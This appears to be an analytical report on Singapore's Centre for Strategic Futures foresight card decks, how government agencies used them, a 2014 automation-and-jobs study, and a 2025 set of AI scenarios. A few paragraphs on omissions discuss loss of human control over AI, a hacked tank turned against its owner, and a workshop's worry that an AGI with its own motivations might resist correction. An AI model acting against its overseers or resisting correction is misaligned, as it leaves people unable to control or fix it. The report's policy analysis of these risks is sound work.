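Parkash did not discuss generative AI, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, which writes fluent text, in 2020 and had shown an image generator, DALL-E, in January 2021. In her essay, people still run the fake accounts and make the online content that earns money. Three years later, *AI, Technology & Singapore* (2025), an article in the Civil Service College's journal ETHOS, covered much of what she had left out. The article is by Liana Tang, who had moved from CSF to the Smart Nation Strategy Office. Tang warned that generative AI could greatly increase the supply of tailored falsehoods, and that criminals were starting to use deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings and images, in scams. In one of her scenarios, Singaporeans retreat to a closed internet that admits only accredited organisations. They choose this separate network because they feel safer there,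 whereas CSF had asked in 2016 about a split between incompatible blocs.

Tang also covered American limits on China's access to advanced chips, and feared that Singapore might have to give up some diplomatic freedom to keep its access to technology. Parkash's passage on supply chains mentions car parts but not chips. The broad US controls on AI chips date from October 2022, too late for Parkash to describe, but the United States had cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips in 2020, and the Centre had written a discussion paper on a US–China technology and trade war in 2018.

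CSF also paid more attention to states losing power than to what a state could do with AI. The exception is another story in *Foresight*, "Crossing the Street" by Yip Jia Qi. In it, the government gives every adult a free phone that collects data for AI and can sense its owner's emotions. A laser in orbit kills a man for jaywalking when he runs across the road to catch a bus.

The most serious omission from the 2035 cards and Parkash's essay is the loss of human control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. By 2025 the Singapore government took this problem seriously enough to support the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities for AI safety that includes ways to control powerful systems.

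The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) did consider dangerous AI in the Future Deck, where it asked, "Would you let the drone choose its target?" It wrote that 30% of US military aircraft were already drones and better AI might let robots make lethal decisions if they could follow the law of armed conflict. They would have to weigh military necessity against harm to people, and researchers were developing "ethics software" to judge, for example, whether a missile would damage a nearby civilian building. On another card, CSF imagined an enemy who hacks a tank and persuades it to act against its owner's wishes. Neither card covers an AI system that resists control by itself, because people deliberately hand over a decision in the first case and lose control to other people in the second.

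In September 2018, the Centre for Strategic Futures held a workshop with two Cambridge research centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The participants discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have abilities as broad as a human's. One of them argued that an AGI with nothing but goals would become a "savant" that put all its energy into its tasks. He proposed raising an AGI like a child for about 15 years before it became autonomous. He also thought that people could not then treat it as a slave, which would be a problem if they had built it to serve them.

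The concern about single-minded pursuit of a goal is close to what safety researchers worry about now. The remedy is less convincing, because children start with human feelings and companies train new models in months. In the workshop report, Leon Kong and his co-authors added that an AGI needs motivations and a sense of self to empathise with people, but a system with its own motivations might be harder to correct. Their warning about an AI race is more convincing today. They wrote that talk of national dominance could encourage countries to cut corners on safety and even lead to real conflict. Some participants hoped for international norms, but others doubted that countries with such different values would agree on any.

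The workshop shows that CSF knew about these risks three years before it developed the 2040 deck, but civil servants who use only the cards may never see the workshop report. If CSF included a loss of control over AI in the deck, the five wildcards would be a natural place for it. CSF's later publications give little sign that it has taken up the subject. None of the ten newest items on its *Media Centre* page, which run from December 2024 to August 2026, has AI in the title.

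## How public agencies used the decks

A 2014 study of automation and jobs by CSF and the Ministry of Manpower grew out of CSF's Future Deck. It is the clearest example of CSF's cards affecting government work, and neither Driving Forces deck has a comparable record. CSF has described workshops, scenarios and a game connected with the 2035 deck, but has rarely named the agencies that took part or any decision that followed.

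### Five exercises

In the later copy of the 2035 deck, the Centre for Strategic Futures suggests using the cards in workshops to choose issues for further research, examine how they affect public policy and write scenarios. It then offers "5 ways to play":

- Read the cards, note which ones surprise you or ring true, and discuss them with colleagues.
- Rank some of the cards by how much each force will affect you or your organisation, and consider what to do now.
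- Score each force by how well prepared your organisation is, and combine the scores across the team.
- Connect some of the cards to current events, and work out where those events might lead.
- Combine three to five forces into a scenario, written as headlines or a short story, and look for solutions to the problems in it.

CSF intends the scoring exercise to show how ready an organisation is and what its blind spots are. Suppose five officers at a transport agency score the human substitution card. CSF sets no scale, so they choose one from 1 (unprepared) to 5 (fully prepared). Three officers who license vehicles and plan roads give a 4, because the agency already has rules for testing driverless cars. The officer who deals with bus companies gives a 2, because nobody has considered what bus drivers will do once they are replaced. The head of personnel gives a 1, because software may soon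 do the work of the agency's own clerks.

The disagreement shows that the agency has prepared for the vehicles but not for the people. A team that reports only its average, a tolerable-looking 3, would miss this.

The exercise can't reveal a blind spot that everyone shares. If none of the five had thought of the drivers or the clerks, they might all have given a 4. As a partial remedy, the Centre for Strategic Futures suggests in *Conversations for the Future* that groups discuss the cards they ranked low in case everyone has neglected something, though inviting a bus driver to take part would probably help more.

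### The study that followed the Future Deck

Kwa Chin Lum of the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) wrote in the centre's yearbook, *Foresight 2014* (also known as *Sight*), that conversations about the issue cards in 2013 had produced key questions for further research. By then, CSF had run workshops with users of the cards ranging from the Singapore Armed Forces to the National Trades Union Congress, and had shared the cards with risk officers at the ministries responsible for manpower and the environment. Courses for promising civil servants had used them too. CSF does not report what any of these users did differently afterwards.

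The record is better for automation. In mid-2013 every ministry voted on which issues concerned it most, and automation and jobs came top, according to an article in CSF's *Foresight 2015* (2015) that CSF and the Ministry of Manpower adapted from their joint study. Twenty-six agencies rated how strongly an issue would affect them, how ready they were and whether it needed attention within five years. CSF then picked three clusters of issues for further study and looked for partner agencies that wanted to turn the research into policy options.

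The cards probably helped bring about the study, since automation was on one of them and agencies discussed them in workshops before the vote and the study took place. But the ministry might have studied automation anyway, because Frey and Osborne's paper on computerisation drew worldwide attention to the subject in September 2013.

The team began with Frey and Osborne's ratings of how easily computers could take over each American occupation. It compared these with the ministry's own ratings of "good jobs" in Singapore, which depended on how pay rose with age, and added data on who held the jobs. It estimated that more than a third of the jobs held by Singapore citizens were at risk of automation within five to twenty years, compared with nearly half of all jobs in the United States. Lee later used the same method and put Singapore's share at about a quarter. The gap shows that such estimates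 are rough, and it may have arisen because the two teams counted different workers or matched American occupations to local ones differently.

The team also interviewed about 30 business owners, educators and industry professionals on four kinds of work, because a firm may decide not to automate a job even if it could.

| Work | What the team expected |
|---|---|
| Precision engineering | Small robots that are easy to reprogram would spread, with few job losses at first |
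| Accounting | Software would prepare accounts and tax returns and write basic reports, while accountants advised clients and handled disputes |
| Nursing | Machines would help to move patients and dispense medicine, leaving nurses more time for personal care |
| Driving | Drivers would face the greatest risk of losing their jobs and might find it hard to retrain |

PLC Industries, an engineering firm, had bought two robotic arms and found that one worker could do tasks that had taken four. The team still expected few early job losses in the industry, because smaller firms were buying robots to cope with a shortage of workers. A lack of technicians and of companies that could fit robots into a production line held firms back.

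The team worried more about jobs that don't require a diploma, such as driving, guarding buildings and serving in shops. Many of the workers are older, and people who have lost other jobs often take this work while they look for something better. Automation could therefore put these workers out of a job and leave other people who lose their jobs without this fallback. The ministry planned to study these jobs further.

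The team recommended grants for automation, subsidised training, and more teaching of social and creative skills. It also discussed taxing capital more and labour less, and paying everyone a basic income, but raised objections to both. It expected new kinds of jobs to appear but thought there might be too few, because in 2010 only 0.5% of American workers were in industries that had not existed ten years earlier.

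### The 2035 deck and the National Scenarios

The best-documented use of a Driving Forces deck is in the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF)'s work on the National Scenarios, which it completed in 2017, although CSF is the only source for this. It has described the three scenarios only in outline, so outsiders can't tell which cards contributed to which scenario.

CSF has mostly disclosed how it presented the scenarios. In a video, a 29-year-old called Adam takes a taxi in three versions of 2035 and tells his fellow passengers about his troubles. CSF also made a game in which players are Singaporeans with some money and social connections. They win by collecting enough of either, but every opportunity requires more than one player has, so they must pool their resources. In one world, opportunities are fewer and require more resources. In another, the best economic opportunities are abroad,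 and in the third, opportunities appear and disappear without warning.

The world with better prospects abroad resembles the card on circulating talent, and the gig workers in "People as businesses" would fit the unpredictable world. But CSF does not say which cards it used for which world.

More than a thousand public officers had played the game by 2017, and many agencies had adapted it. One social agency changed it so that players experienced a mismatch between their skills and the available jobs. CSF wanted officers to feel citizens' anger and despair as well as understand them. Players may learn mainly what the designers believed, since CSF set each round's incentives to produce behaviour that fitted the scenario. CSF partly allowed for this by letting players bend the rules and then discussing what had happened.

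A thousand officers have played the game, but that does not show that it changed a policy. CSF writes that it and its partners in the Strategy Group chose strategy reviews as the next step. It does not name the reviews or report their results.

### Workshops and other agencies' projects

There is even less evidence of agencies using the 2040 deck. In its 2026 handbook *Thinking About Tomorrow*, the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) gives Driving Forces workshops as an example of a cheap foresight project. In these short sessions, people identify the long-term pressures that their organisation should monitor. CSF names no agency that has held one. The handbook also reproduces a newspaper headline from a September 2025 workshop, about a programme for entrepreneurial food-stall holders in 2040. The headline format and the 2040 date would both fit the deck, but CSF doesn't say whether the participants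 used the cards.

In the handbook, CSF also explains how readers can find their own driving forces. Readers collect weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of change, and group those that point in the same direction. For example, a law firm that stops hiring trainees, new software that drafts contracts and a fall in applications to law schools might together suggest a driving force. This method could catch a trend that CSF's interviewees missed, but it is also easy to see a pattern in a few unrelated events.

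Other agencies have made similar products. The Ministry of Defence uses its own deck in workshops to challenge assumptions. The deck is called Emerging Strategic Issues, the same name as an earlier CSF project, which suggests that the ministry borrowed the idea from CSF.

The handbook's accounts of two projects about AI don't mention CSF's cards. In 2025 a team at the Civil Service College wrote four deliberately far-fetched futures for public service training, including one in which AI systems look after public memory. Senior managers and specialists then questioned chatbots that answered as if they lived in those futures.

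The Ministry of Digital Development and Information sends civil servants a fortnightly newsletter on new technology, *CTRL+ALT+FUTURE*. After one issue featured LionGuard, a content-moderation tool built by the government's technology agency, the ministry invited the developers to present it to a senior leader. This result is small but easier to trace than anything CSF has reported for the 2040 deck.

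### Three AI scenarios from the Smart Nation Strategy Office

Liana Tang's 2025 article in ETHOS is the closest thing to a published application of CSF's approach to AI. Tang starts with three driving forces: changes in jobs and the economy, a more complex information ecosystem, and competition between great powers. She then writes a scenario around each.

In "People Interrupted", AI displaces lawyers, brokers and management consultants by 2025. Some lose their jobs, and others keep them but earn less for doing less. Retraining is too slow, and the courses have too few places. People who can both use AI and deal with other people do well, including humanities graduates. Those who have lost work organise politically and demand unemployment insurance and a universal basic income. They also resent civil servants, whose jobs are still safe. Tang asks how the government could encourage employers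 to limit the harm to workers, whether safety nets could provide long-term support for white-collar workers, and which skills would help people thrive. She also asks how the public service could keep its legitimacy if its own staff were spared.

This almost reverses the findings of the Ministry of Manpower study, in which drivers were most at risk and accountants would adapt. Nothing on the scale of Tang's scenario had happened in Singapore by the end of 2025, when unemployment was still about 2%. However, the unemployment rate does not measure pay cuts among people who keep their jobs, which are part of her scenario.

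"Zero Trust" is about deception. A man gets a deepfake call of his young daughter crying for help, rushes home and accidentally runs her over in the carpark. Academics and former technology executives propose a closed internet called InternetGoWhere, and by 2027 every smartphone sold in Singapore is set to use it. Scams still continue, and a convincing false report starts a run on a bank. Tang asks how to protect people when most information is unreliable, and how the government could still reach citizens through channels they trust.

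In "Tribal World", the United States and China separate their technology industries. Singapore benefits at first by offering special visas to AI scientists and businesses. Later, its start-ups leave for larger markets, cloud companies limit service in countries that have not taken a side, and projects in new towns fall years behind. Singaporeans also quarrel over which power to favour. Tang asks which supplies and services would be vulnerable, how people, money and knowledge would move, and how to limit the damage to social cohesion.

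Like CSF, Tang builds scenarios from driving forces and uses the word "digireal" in her article. But she does not cite the 2040 deck, and she could have learned both the method and the word during her years at CSF. The exercise in the 2035 deck also combines several forces, while each of her scenarios mostly follows one. The most disruptive possibilities may come from combinations, such as mass unemployment among professionals at a time when nobody trusts official information.

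### AI as a tool for foresight

In the handbook, the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) recommends using AI to summarise material, explain unfamiliar subjects, challenge an argument and suggest strange possibilities. A team working with the human substitution card could, for instance, ask a model to argue as a taxi driver, a hospital manager and a union leader in turn. CSF warns that people who rely on AI carelessly may lose their skills, and that AI cannot supply an organisation's values or priorities.

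CSF does not warn in this chapter that models sometimes invent facts. Invented facts are a particular danger when looking for weak signals, because a real signal may have only one obscure source and so be hard to tell from an invented one. Models trained on much the same text may also give many agencies similar ideas, which would defeat the purpose of asking for strange ones.

### Why influence is hard to show

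CSF holds most of its workshops inside the government, and its formal report on the Future Deck's issues contained classified information. Even with full access, an outsider would struggle to isolate the effect of a card, because a policy usually has many sources. For example, the government set up a council for SkillsFuture, Singapore's national programme of subsidised training, in 2014, after a review of polytechnic and technical education. The programme began in 2015, the year the automation study appeared. It fits the study's advice, but the study does not claim credit for it.

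In *Conversations for the Future*, the Centre for Strategic Futures writes that the 1997 National Scenarios informed policy, citing the later founding of a national body for volunteering and philanthropy as an example. One of those scenarios, "Hotel Singapore", described a rich country whose residents came and went like hotel guests. A volunteer centre is a sensible response to that prospect, but officials could have wanted one without reading the scenario. A memo from the time citing the scenario would be much stronger evidence.

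Success can also be hard to see. If an agency retrains its bus drivers before driverless buses arrive, few of them lose their livelihoods, and the warning about job losses may look exaggerated in hindsight.

There are few independent assessments. The School of International Futures, a British non-profit, included Singapore in a comparison of foresight systems that it produced for the UK government in 2021. The comparison covers how governments organise such work but does not cover whether particular cards changed decisions.

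The Centre for Strategic Futures argues in *Thinking About Tomorrow* that process matters as well as product. In its view, a report or deck has value only if it starts new conversations, which in turn improve the next report. The Centre accepts that the impact is "not always immediate or measurable" and suggests looking for changes in how people behave, such as sharing the work, discussing subjects they used to avoid, noticing changes earlier or bringing more people into a decision.

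This is a reasonable defence of workshops. Two officers who meet over a card about automation may work together better when a large employer starts replacing its staff. But most of these signs are easy for an organiser to find, since people who enjoyed a workshop often say it made them more curious. A harder test is whether an agency notices changes earlier. An agency could test this with the scoring exercise in the 2035 deck by recording its scores, repeating the exercise every year and checking whether it had been ready for what happened. CSF has not published any such scores.
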